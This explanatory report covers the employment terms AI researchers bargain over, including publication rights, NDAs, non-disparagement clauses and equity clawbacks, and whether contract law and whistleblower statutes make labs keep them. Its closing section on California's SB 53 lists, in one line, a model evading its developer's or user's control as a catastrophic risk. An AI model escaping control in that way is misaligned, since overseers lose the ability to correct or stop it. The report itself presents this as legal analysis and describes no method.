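# Employment terms that AI researchers negotiate, and how far they constrain companies

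## What researchers and companies bargain over

AI researchers' employment contracts cover pay and duties, but also whether researchers may publish, how much independence safety teams have, what happens to employees' shares when they leave, and whether they may criticise the company afterwards. Researchers can negotiate these terms when they join, while they work there and when they leave. The terms also matter to people outside the companies, because employees often see risks first. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who advised a group of AI company insiders in 2024, called employees "an important line of safety defence" in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. It is harder to establish how much these terms change what companies do.

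When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he had to choose between shares worth about $1.7 million and the right to criticise the company. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it and was willing to lose the shares, but OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

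The best-known AI researchers, a small group, have more bargaining power than almost any other employees. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep such people. An engineer in a first job signs many of the same documents but has much less power to change them.

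### The offer letter

The offer letter sets salary, shares and role, and a sought-after candidate can most easily ask for more at this stage. The candidate might ask for a publication right, which lets a researcher publish results even if the company objects. They might also ask for a guaranteed budget of computing power. Large experiments on AI models need many expensive chips, so freedom to choose a topic is of little use to a researcher who has no chips to study it with.

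People who assess their own company's risks usually demand independence for the safety team, in the form of a guaranteed budget, computing power, a reporting line or a veto. The reporting line determines who sets the team's priorities and who hears its bad news, and it can change. In August 2026, for example, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes worries that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

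It is unclear how often researchers get any of this in writing. Curi's list of perks for elite staff includes favourable share schedules and loose rules on public posting, but not a right to publish or a computing budget. Money clearly matters. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Fortune (2026) that colleagues were leaving for several reasons, including cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and the chance to get shares in the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed on a stock exchange. Some researchers also felt that work on Gemini, Google's commercial AI model, was displacing the open-ended science that had drawn academics to the lab.

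In the United States, employment is at-will by default, meaning either side may end it at any time for any lawful reason. A promise about next year's research therefore protects the researcher less than it appears to, since they may no longer have the job by then.

### The working contract

Nearly every researcher signs a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which is a promise not to disclose non-public information. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. If a newspaper reveals that a lab skipped a safety test, a former employee who repeats the story and calls the lab reckless would breach a non-disparagement clause but not an NDA. Praising the lab could still breach an NDA if it revealed an unreleased test score.

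Journalists often confuse non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with non-disparagement clauses. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* uses "NDA" for a non-disparagement clause, and Quartz did the same when writing about OpenAI. The confusion hides a disagreement about how much harm an ordinary NDA does. In a discussion that the user simeon_c started on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one participant defended NDAs as standard and reasonable. He had signed about three of OpenAI's, including one for a talk and one for an event. Another replied that people who can't tell exactly what an agreement covers tend to share almost nothing about the company. Both can be right, because a promise to protect one set of technical data restricts a person much less than a promise covering everything a full-time employee learns.

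Pre-publication review is a company's right to read a paper before release, and sometimes to delay, edit or block it. How much it restricts researchers depends on the terms. If the company has thirty days to comment and the researcher may then publish regardless, the review delays publication by a month at most. But a researcher who needs the company's approval for every paper has no right to publish, no matter how many papers the company approves.

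Two further terms make it harder to leave. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time, and a long notice period keeps a person on the payroll, sometimes with no work to do, before they can start a new job. Former DeepMind employees said that six-month non-competes were common there and that some senior researchers had one-year agreements, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*; Google called its rules standard market practice. Researchers are paid during this time but still lose something, because a year is a long absence from a fast-moving field. These terms also weaken a researcher's other demands, most of which rest on the threat of joining a competitor.

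The law puts some limits on these terms. It forbids retaliation against someone for making a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger. Sayidali and colleagues explain that American protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, but an AI system can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law.

Companies also negotiate similar terms with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors given nearly the same access as employees under a contract that sets what they may publish. The two sides bargain over how much the evaluator may see and how much the company may cut from the report.

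### The exit papers and the shares

Companies often give departing employees further documents to sign. The main one is usually a release of legal claims, in which the employee gives up the right to sue over the employment, and the company may add a non-disparagement clause. In return, the company ordinarily pays severance that the employee would not otherwise receive. Before May 2024, OpenAI's documents instead made signing a condition of keeping shares the employee had already earned, which is why equity terms matter so much here.

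Vested equity means shares or share-like units that an employee has earned by working for a set time. In a listed company, the holder can sell them on the stock market on any trading day. In a private company, the holder usually has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which shareholders can sell their shares for cash. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes one in which investors bought employees' "profit units", essentially rights to part of OpenAI's future profits.

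In a hypothetical case, a researcher joins a private lab with a grant of 4,000 units, of which 1,000 vest at the end of each year. Investors pay $500 a unit throughout. During her third year, the lab holds a tender offer and she sells 1,000 units for $500,000 before tax. She resigns at the end of that year, when 3,000 units have vested. The last 1,000 lapse, whatever she signs. She leaves with 2,000 vested units, worth $1 million on paper.

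Now the lab asks her to sign a non-disparagement clause, and she refuses. If the lab can cancel her units, she loses the whole $1 million. If it can force her to sell at $50 a unit, she receives $100,000 and loses $900,000. Both are examples of an equity clawback, which is a company's power to cancel or take back vested equity, or to force its sale at a low price. The lab might also leave her units alone but shut her out of future tender offers. She would still own $1 million on paper but might not be able to spend any of it for years. She also risks more money by speaking if the company succeeds. If the units double in value after she leaves, she has $2 million to lose.

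Vox's May 2024 investigation of OpenAI, which North County Cruisers reposted, quoted a letter that required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. OpenAI's equity documents also gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. One former employee who declined to sign was warned that he could not join future sales.

Even holders in good standing depend on the company's conditions when they want to sell. OpenAI's tender offer of late 2024 was open only to people who had received their units more than two years earlier, Fortune (2024) reported. It capped each seller at $10 million and gave current employees priority over former ones if too many wanted to sell. By the October 2025 sale, the cap was $30 million. More than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion in total in that sale, and about 75 of them reached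 the cap, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). A stock-market listing would reduce the company's control over sales only gradually, since a lock-up period may bar holders from selling for some time afterwards, as Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026) warns.

Some exit agreements are also secret. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the OpenAI story, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it (the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the passage). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because they are satisfied or because they signed an agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written after Piper's reporting, proposed that former staff who were free to speak say so publicly, so that readers could draw their own conclusions about the rest.

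### Whom a term binds

Publication rights, computing budgets, reporting lines and vesting schedules bind the company. The researcher needs to get these terms in writing, and benefits only if the company then honors them. Confidentiality, non-compete and non-disparagement clauses bind the researcher, who tries to have them removed or narrowed. Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* quotes Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who moved to Microsoft, as saying of non-competes, "don't sign these contracts." The article also notes that people who need a steady income may find it difficult to refuse.

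Researchers can negotiate a narrower confidentiality clause, for example one with an end date, an exception for safety concerns, or a list of the information that counts as confidential. Refusing a clause when leaving a company does not cancel earlier promises. Kokotajlo wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he had taken on no new obligations when he left OpenAI, but that the confidentiality terms he accepted on joining still applied. He could still give his opinion of the company but could not disclose much of the evidence for it.

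In May 2024, OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them.

### Contracts, promises and customs

Researchers rely on three kinds of assurance, which differ a good deal in strength. A contract term is part of a signed agreement, and a court may be able to enforce it. A public promise is a statement by the company or its executives about what the company will do. A custom is something the company usually allows but has not committed to keep allowing.

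In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind's British staff were in dispute with the company over contract clauses that forbade them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that employees found these clauses in their contracts and that many had signed as a condition of getting the job. An executive told staff that Google does not apply the ban to former employees. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the company also removed the post-employment part from contracts for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. Longer-serving staff therefore had only the executive's assurance, which a later executive could withdraw, and they wanted the clause itself removed. One of them said that if Google could not enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

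When OpenAI retreated in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on social media that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", but the company's equity documents still gave it wide powers over former employees' units. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI later wrote to former staff individually that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". A written assurance to an individual is firmer than a social media post, but this one did not limit OpenAI's discretion over tender offers.

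Custom is formally the weakest of these, but it may account for much of the freedom that prominent researchers have. Curi describes "largely freewheeling policies" under which they comment on the AI race and disparage rivals on the social network X. They can do this because their employers need them, and a company that found replacements easier to hire could tighten the rules without breaching any agreement.

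### Three kinds of effect

An employment term can matter in three ways, and the evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

The easiest effect to establish is a change in the term itself, because anyone with the old and new documents can compare them. OpenAI removed a clause from its exit papers, and Google removed one from its new British contracts. Such a change may make little difference to how a company behaves. OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so the change helped by making former employees feel freer to speak.

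**The public or a regulator learns something.** After leaving, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. He understood that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it found out. Microsoft disputed the account and said that the tests had used no OpenAI models. Even so, readers learned of an allegation they could not otherwise have weighed. The disclosure does not show that a favourable term made it possible, because researchers may speak despite a restrictive one. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, told the BBC that she had decided to disregard her non-disparagement clause.

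A company might change a decision about research, release or customers, for example by delaying a model, funding safety work it had meant to drop, or turning down a military contract. This effect would matter most to people outside the company, and it is the hardest to show.

Employees' influence is hard to isolate, partly because several pressures usually arrive together. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. A company spokesperson said the technology and the speed of its progress ultimately drove the company's positions. Other people close to the companies pointed to the political backlash against AI and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents. All three explanations fit the events, and each side has a reason to prefer its own. Even if the employees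 are right, their influence seems to have come from their scarcity and a custom of open argument. No one has identified a written term as the cause.

In late May 2024, OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee, shortly after two leaders of its long-term safety team resigned and the company's exit papers became public. The resignations may have prompted the committee, but the timing doesn't establish this. OpenAI announced in the same week that it had begun training a new flagship model, which would also be a reason to set up such a committee. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing the company's internal deliberations, which confidentiality agreements cover.

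A term can also constrain a company without outsiders noticing. If executives drop a reckless plan because they expect a researcher to object in public, no one resigns and no journalist hears of it. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that a term has no influence, though it is no evidence that the term works. A persuasive argument that a term worked would require a dated decision, testimony or documents about the reasons for it, and some ground for thinking that the company would have decided otherwise if the researcher had lacked the term.

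## Why a promise to a researcher is hard to enforce

Economic theory and contract law both give reasons to expect some employment terms to restrain a company and others to fail. The more hopeful reasons start with the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished between leaving a disappointing organisation, which he called exit, and staying to complain, which he called voice. Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who could easily leave. Hirschman was writing about customers, and according to *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, Freeman and Medoff first applied his theory to employees in 1984.

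The best-known AI researchers can leave more easily than most employees. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Top researchers say that besides pay, they care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A lab can therefore attract them by promising these things, and may lose them if it breaks the promise.

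Breaking a promise should also make later hiring harder, because candidates talk to people who have left. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never delivered the resources it had promised its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Anyone who knows this has good reason to ask OpenAI for a firmer commitment. But the damage to recruitment seems to have been bearable. Shazeer joined OpenAI two years later, and Axios cites a report that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, was returning.

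*What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post on LessWrong, compares resignation to a nuclear bomb because people who resign for ethical reasons give up all their bargaining power with that employer. Colleagues who stay can continue to press the complaint. When researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race to build powerful AI, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had written, Fortune (2026) reported. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's alignment science work.

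Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that a few committed employees can influence AI development, because building anything new takes many people. It concedes that executives control the budgets, which run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more for a single model, and that others will replace those who resign.

### What a contract leaves out

A researcher could avoid relying on threats by trying to get every promise in writing. Hart (2017), in his economics Nobel lecture *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains why this only partly works. In his example, a power plant is built next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later the ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine can keep delivering high-ash coal or charge a lot to switch, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive. Economists call this the hold-up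 problem. The owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open about its use, which is called the residual control right.

Suppose a researcher's contract guarantees her team a tenth of an AI lab's computing power. The contract might not specify whether the team gets the newest chips, whether the guarantee continues during a large training run, or who decides that a project counts as safety research. Because the company owns the chips and the models, it can settle each of these questions in its own favour without breaching the contract. She could ask for a more detailed contract, but the field changes too quickly for either side to list every question that will come up.

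Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, model the problem with two dates. At the first date the parties sign a contract, and each then puts in effort that no contract can specify. At the second date, once circumstances are clear, the owner of each asset chooses the actions that the contract left open, unless the other side pays for a different choice. Because the parties can renegotiate at no cost, they always settle on the choice that gives them the greatest combined benefit. Ownership affects how they split that benefit, and a party who expects a small share puts in less effort at the start. A researcher who expects the lab to take back her chips might therefore spend her time on skills and results that she can carry to another employer.

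The model includes only benefits to the two parties. If a planned release endangers the public, the company and the worried researcher can agree on a deal that suits them both, such as a large raise, without reducing the danger. Something like this may have happened at DeepMind. Its founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google raised salaries and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed, according to a New York Times account cited in Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

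Grossman and Hart also argue that when one company buys another, the owner "cannot commit himself to intervene selectively". An owner who promises to interfere only when necessary still decides when that is. DeepMind's founders tried to limit this power when they sold the company to Google in 2014. They turned down about twice as much money from Facebook, and Google accepted clauses that barred military use of DeepMind's technology and put any future artificial general intelligence under an independent ethics board. Lovely writes that the board met once, in 2015. The founders got Google to agree to a board, but a clause that made Google consult it and follow its advice would have been much harder to write.

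Hart notes, however, that if nobody else can run the coal mine, its manager can demand a huge raise even after the power plant has bought the mine. Similarly, a researcher the company cannot replace has power that does not depend on her contract. Other researchers have to rely much more on what their contracts say and on whether a court will enforce them.

### What a court can order

A company can also dismiss the researcher who holds the promise. *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* (Krawiec and Oman, 2025) explains that most American employees work at will, and that contracts for a fixed number of years are rare outside a small group of chief executives, athletes and entertainers. A very sought-after researcher might be able to negotiate one, but American courts do not order the parties to carry out a contract for personal services. The injured side can usually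 only claim money, which is often too little and difficult to collect.

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, courts cannot order an employer to carry out an obligation to employ someone, under section 3390, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They generally cannot use an injunction to get the same result either. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3423* includes an exception for some written contracts for services of a special, unique or intellectual kind, but this mainly helps employers, who may use such an injunction to stop a star from performing for a competitor.

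A case from the 1980s shows how little money a court may award. Interactive Data Corporation fired Daniel Foley, a branch manager, after he told the company that the FBI was investigating his boss for suspected embezzlement at an earlier job. In 1988 the California Supreme Court ruled that employees could sue for larger damages if their dismissal violated a fundamental public policy, but not merely because the employer had acted in bad faith. Foley could sue only over an implied promise not to fire him without good cause, and could recover only lost pay, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Some Believe Ruling Will Actually Aid Fired Workers*.

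Lost pay is a poor measure of the harm when a lab fires a safety researcher. If a competitor hires her a month later at a higher salary, she has lost almost nothing that a court would count, even if the lab has gone ahead with the release she objected to. The demand for her skills, which gave her bargaining power before the dispute, also reduces the damages she can recover.

Normally, only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it. If a lab breaks a promise to fund safety research, the researchers have still received their salaries, and the people whom the research might have protected have no contract with the lab. A promise in a blog post is even harder to enforce, unless an employee can show that it became part of the terms of employment.

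Company policies sometimes do become binding in this way, but the employer may be able to cancel them. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised its managers job security, through retraining and reassignment, for as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992 and later chose not to present evidence that such a change had occurred. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled four to three that an employer may end an open-ended policy of this kind after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as it doesn't interfere with vested benefits. Of the 60 managers who sued, 52 had already lost because they had signed releases.

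A lab's standing promise to support a safety team looks a lot like Pacific Bell's policy. Shares an employee has already earned look more like the vested benefits, although the equity documents may contain conditions the employee accepted at the outset. Arizona's highest court, unlike California's, decided that an employer needs its employees' agreement to change a policy that has become part of their contracts.

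British courts can go further. In *Tesco Stores Ltd v Union of Shop, Distributive and Allied Workers* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered extra pay that the supermarket chain had offered to staff who agreed to move to other distribution centres. Their contracts called the extra pay "permanent", but also let Tesco dismiss them on notice. In 2021 Tesco told them to give up the extra pay or be dismissed and offered the same job without it. The judges unanimously restored an injunction against Tesco. They found that an implied term in the contracts stopped Tesco from dismissing people in order to remove the pay, and that damages would be inadequate because calculating them would involve so much speculation.

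This is somewhat encouraging for DeepMind's staff in London. But British judges will order an employer to keep someone on only if mutual trust has survived, as it had at Tesco, which was ready to rehire these workers immediately. A researcher who has accused executives of recklessness may find it much harder to show that trust has survived. Tesco also remained free to dismiss the workers for any other reason.

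Krawiec and Oman want American courts to order the parties to carry out an employment contract when both have agreed to this remedy in writing and have roughly equal bargaining power, for instance because the employee has a lawyer. Elite AI researchers might well meet these conditions. But the proposal is largely about holding employees to their promises, so a researcher who signed such a contract could lose the freedom to leave, which is her best source of bargaining power.

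### What speaking costs one person

Terms that bind the researcher work differently, because a company may never have to enforce them. Suppose a researcher leaves a private lab with $2 million in vested equity and refuses to sign a non-disparagement clause. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will cancel her shares if she criticises it. Her expected loss is then 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. If she puts the chance at 50%, the expected loss is $1 million.

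Suppose there is also a 40% chance that, if she keeps her shares, the company will exclude her from future tender offers. She would then wait years for her money, and she counts the delay and added risk as a $500,000 loss. If she puts the chance of cancellation at 5%, this adds 95% × 40% × $500,000, or $190,000, to her expected loss. Legal advice and correspondence cost another $50,000. Her total is $340,000, and more than half of it comes from possible exclusion from tender offers.

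Even if she fully believed a promise never to cancel her shares, she would therefore still face an expected loss of $250,000. OpenAI's assurances to former staff in 2024 had this gap.

Suppose that she cares enough about speaking to give up $100,000 for it. The public might gain many millions from what she knows, but she would bear the whole cost and receive none of that gain, so she stays silent. If other leavers make similar calculations, they stay silent too, and the company can truthfully say that it has never cancelled anyone's shares. She can't learn much from that record about what would happen if she spoke, because nobody has tested the company by speaking.

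A lawyer might tell her that the clause is probably unenforceable, since a company generally cannot attach new conditions to something an employee already owns without offering anything in return. That would lower her estimate of the risk without removing it. (Statistical studies have measured how unenforceable clauses affect workers' behaviour.)

The calculation so far also assumes that she cares only about her average outcome, which is unrealistic for someone with most of her wealth in one company. Suppose she has $200,000 besides the shares. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, she would pay about $249,000 to avoid a 5% chance of losing the $2 million, about two and a half times the expected loss.

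Some people will speak anyway. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* treated voice as usually a burden, but he later discussed situations in which the burden becomes a benefit. A researcher may find speaking satisfying, or find silence unbearable. This would help explain why Kokotajlo was willing to lose his shares, but a company can keep most of its problems private without silencing everyone.

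### When many people refuse

Suppose instead that 50 leavers with similar holdings together refuse to sign. If the company cancelled all their shares, it would be taking $100 million from people who could sue jointly and warn future recruits. Each leaver might now reasonably estimate a 1% chance of cancellation and a 10% chance of being excluded from share sales. If they split a legal bill of $500,000, each pays $10,000.

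| Expected cost to one leaver | Alone, 5% chance of cancellation | Alone, 50% chance | With 49 others, 1% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancelled shares | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Exclusion from sales | $190,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 |
| Legal fees | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $340,000 | $1,150,000 | $79,500 |

The researcher who would give up $100,000 to speak now does so. The probabilities are invented, but the result depends mainly on the company finding it harder to punish 50 people than one. It also depends on what she expects the others to do. If she believes they will all sign, she faces the full risk of punishment for refusing alone, so she signs too. A group can therefore stay silent even though every member would prefer a joint refusal.

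Employees find it hard to coordinate in this way over exit agreements because they leave at different times and secrecy clauses may keep them from comparing terms. The company can also privately offer the most influential person better terms. One person's public refusal to sign can help by showing others who leave that they would not be alone, but employees can do more by organising before they leave. One reader of *What if AI safety employees unionised* pointed out that union contracts already allow dismissal only for just cause, which would directly address the at-will problem.

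### The company's reasons

Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Researchers take valuable knowledge to competitors. Axios reports that OpenAI employs over 400 former Apple employees, and that Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to get secrets out of job candidates. A researcher who publishes an unfixed weakness in a model could also help an attacker, even if she means well. And if employees expect their memos to appear in a newspaper, they may stop writing frankly about risks, which would leave executives less informed.

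The law's reluctance to enforce employment contracts hurts companies too. A lab can spend heavily on a researcher's experiments and then lose her to a competitor a few months later. Krawiec and Oman argue that employers use clawbacks and non-competes partly because courts will not make employees stay for the period they promised. The majority in *Asmus* worried that employers unable to drop an expensive policy when business conditions changed might have to cut back or close an operation.

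After a bitter dispute, a company and a departing employee may both want to agree not to criticise each other. The employee may be glad to accept this along with severance, especially if she is worried about her reputation. A ban on all such agreements would prevent her from offering her silence in exchange for severance.

These arguments justify confidentiality much better than they justify non-disparagement. Apple's trade secrets would be just as safe if its former employees could criticise Apple using public facts. Offering a departing employee new money for her silence is also quite different from threatening to take away shares she has already earned.

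### What to expect from the cases

If this reasoning is right, terms should hold better when a researcher can use them without further cooperation from the company. Someone with a right to publish after thirty days can post her paper once that period ends. Once she has shares that she can sell on an open market, or a signed release from a non-disparagement clause, the company has little left to withhold. A computing budget, however, depends on managers continuing to provide chips, and a veto over releases is useful only if executives respect it when a delay would be expensive. Evidence that labs regularly kept unwritten promises of computing power while their commercial teams were short of chips, or often blocked papers that researchers had a clear right to publish, would count against this prediction.

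Researchers will probably also lose bargaining power once companies can replace them, junior staff sooner than famous scientists. Labs will probably offer fewer guarantees as AI systems take over more research. Axios reports that some researchers already worry about this. Lovely argues that AI workers' power is near its peak, because a company that fully automates AI research can buy more chips instead of hiring people, though in May 2026 he didn't expect full automation by the end of that year.

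Others think researchers have even less time. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that stock-market listings and competition will soon make it impossible to build safety into the industry. One reader called its claim that safety researchers had already lost their leverage "really, really false". Listings could weaken current employees' influence over what a lab does, but they may also make former employees freer to criticise it, because a company has much less to threaten them with once they can sell their shares freely.

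## Which terms the law overrides or protects

Some laws cancel part of a confidentiality agreement or non-disparagement clause that a researcher has signed, and others forbid the company to punish her for breaking it. Under nearly all of these laws, the protection depends on what she discloses and to whom, so the same clause may be void when she talks to a state prosecutor but binding when she talks to a newspaper.

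### Exit papers in California

California's rule against silencing employees about illegal conduct previously applied only to documents they had to sign to get a raise or bonus or to keep their jobs, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In 2021, SB 331 extended the rule to exit agreements. Under *California Government Code § 12964.5*, an exit agreement cannot prohibit a person from disclosing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace", which includes harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A provision that breaks the rule is unenforceable. The employer must also tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so.

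Unlike most whistleblower laws, SB 331 lets a former employee with evidence of illegal conduct take it to anyone, including a regulator, a colleague or a reporter. But employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. The law therefore does not help a researcher who thinks a lab is reckless but does not think it is breaking the law.

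*California Labor Code § 1102.5*, the state's general whistleblower statute, covers employees in every industry. It bars employers from having a policy that stops employees from reporting a suspected violation of a law or regulation to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. Employees keep this right even when such reports are part of their job, which matters for safety staff. The statute does not protect reports to journalists. Employers face fines of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to Shouse Law Group, a law firm.

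### Federal rules on silence

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, bars companies from impeding anyone who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. They may not enforce a confidentiality agreement, or threaten to, for that purpose. The rule applies to any "person", so it covers private companies as well as public ones. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule.

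A company can break the rule without ever enforcing the clause. According to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026), about 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer signed separation agreements that violated the rule. The agreements let them report to regulators but made them give up any whistleblower award. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) notes that there was no evidence that anyone had enforced this term. The company settled for $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement, according to NYU SEED's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). Such a penalty would be trivial for a leading AI company. The rule also doesn't protect an employee whose only worry is that a model is dangerous. She would also need to suspect a securities violation, such as the company misleading investors about the danger.

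Federal labour law protects employees who act together over wages, hours and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces this law, ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered 11 furloughed employees severance if they kept the agreement confidential and made no statements that could harm the hospital's image. The Board held that merely offering such broad terms was illegal, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) explains.

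The *McLaren Macomb* ruling may not last. In April 2026 the Board's two Republican members applied it but said they were open to reconsidering it once they had a third vote. The Senate gave them that vote in August by confirming James Macy, which created a 3-1 Republican majority, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Later that month the Board's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, listed the ruling among the precedents she wants to overturn, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. The new majority's first reversal instead concerned the discipline of workers for outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

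Carey hopes to use the case of Leena Mammen, a radiologist whose situation partly resembles that of an AI researcher holding shares. Her employer, Valley Radiology, had paid her a $50,000 signing bonus and could reclaim part of it if she left within a year. When she resigned early, it offered to let her keep the money if she promised not to disparage the company, but she didn't sign. In March 2026 a judge found the offer illegal and told the employer to make it again without the unlawful clauses, but did not order it to forgive the debt.

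In *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to the Respondent's Exceptions*, Bandini asks the Board to strike down only overly broad, explicit waivers of labour rights. Even under this test, Mammen's non-disparagement clause would fail, because it explicitly stopped her from helping other employees with cases before the Board. The clause keeping the agreement secret would survive. If the Board rejects the new test, Bandini wants it to return to a 2020 rule, which allowed employers to offer such terms if the agreement was voluntary, the circumstances were not coercive and the terms did not affect accrued benefits. A threat to cancel vested equity might therefore be illegal even under this more lenient rule, if the Board treated the equity as an accrued benefit.

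Labour law protects AI researchers less than this dispute might suggest. It excludes supervisors, so a research lead with the power to hire or discipline people has little protection. A clause may be illegal because it stops employees from discussing their pay, but that doesn't give them a right to reveal what a model can do.

### Britain

In the United Kingdom, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Under section 43J, a term in any agreement between a worker and an employer is void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. This applies to employment contracts, NDAs and settlements signed on leaving. The rest of the term is unaffected. Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism therefore cannot stop a British employee from making a protected disclosure, but the Act does not void the ban on other criticism,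 such as calling Google's strategy foolish.

A worker has to disclose information, and an unsupported opinion doesn't count. She must reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One is that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". Danger to a single person is enough, even if no one has broken a law.

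A worker qualifies for protection most easily when she tells her employer, and the conditions get stricter as the audience gets wider. If she goes to an official regulator on the government's list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. If she tells a journalist, she must also not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have already raised the matter with her employer or the regulator, or reasonably expect retaliation if she did. A tribunal decides whether going to the press was reasonable in the circumstances. If the failure is exceptionally serious, she can go to the press without raising it with her employer or the regulator first.

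If an employer dismisses a researcher for making a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair, however recently she joined. Compensation has no upper limit, which could matter a great deal if she is highly paid.

### SB 53: who may report what

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes further duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

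California's *SB 53* gives its main protection to "covered employees", its term for employees whose job includes judging or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people this includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the definition could include everyone working on information security, because some thefts of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) count as critical safety incidents. On a narrow reading, it might include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The definition does not mention former employees or contractors, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

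A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
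- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very serious harms. If criminals direct a model to attack hospitals, the attack may not count, however many people die, because it has human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model could also threaten hundreds of lives through separate incidents without meeting the definition.

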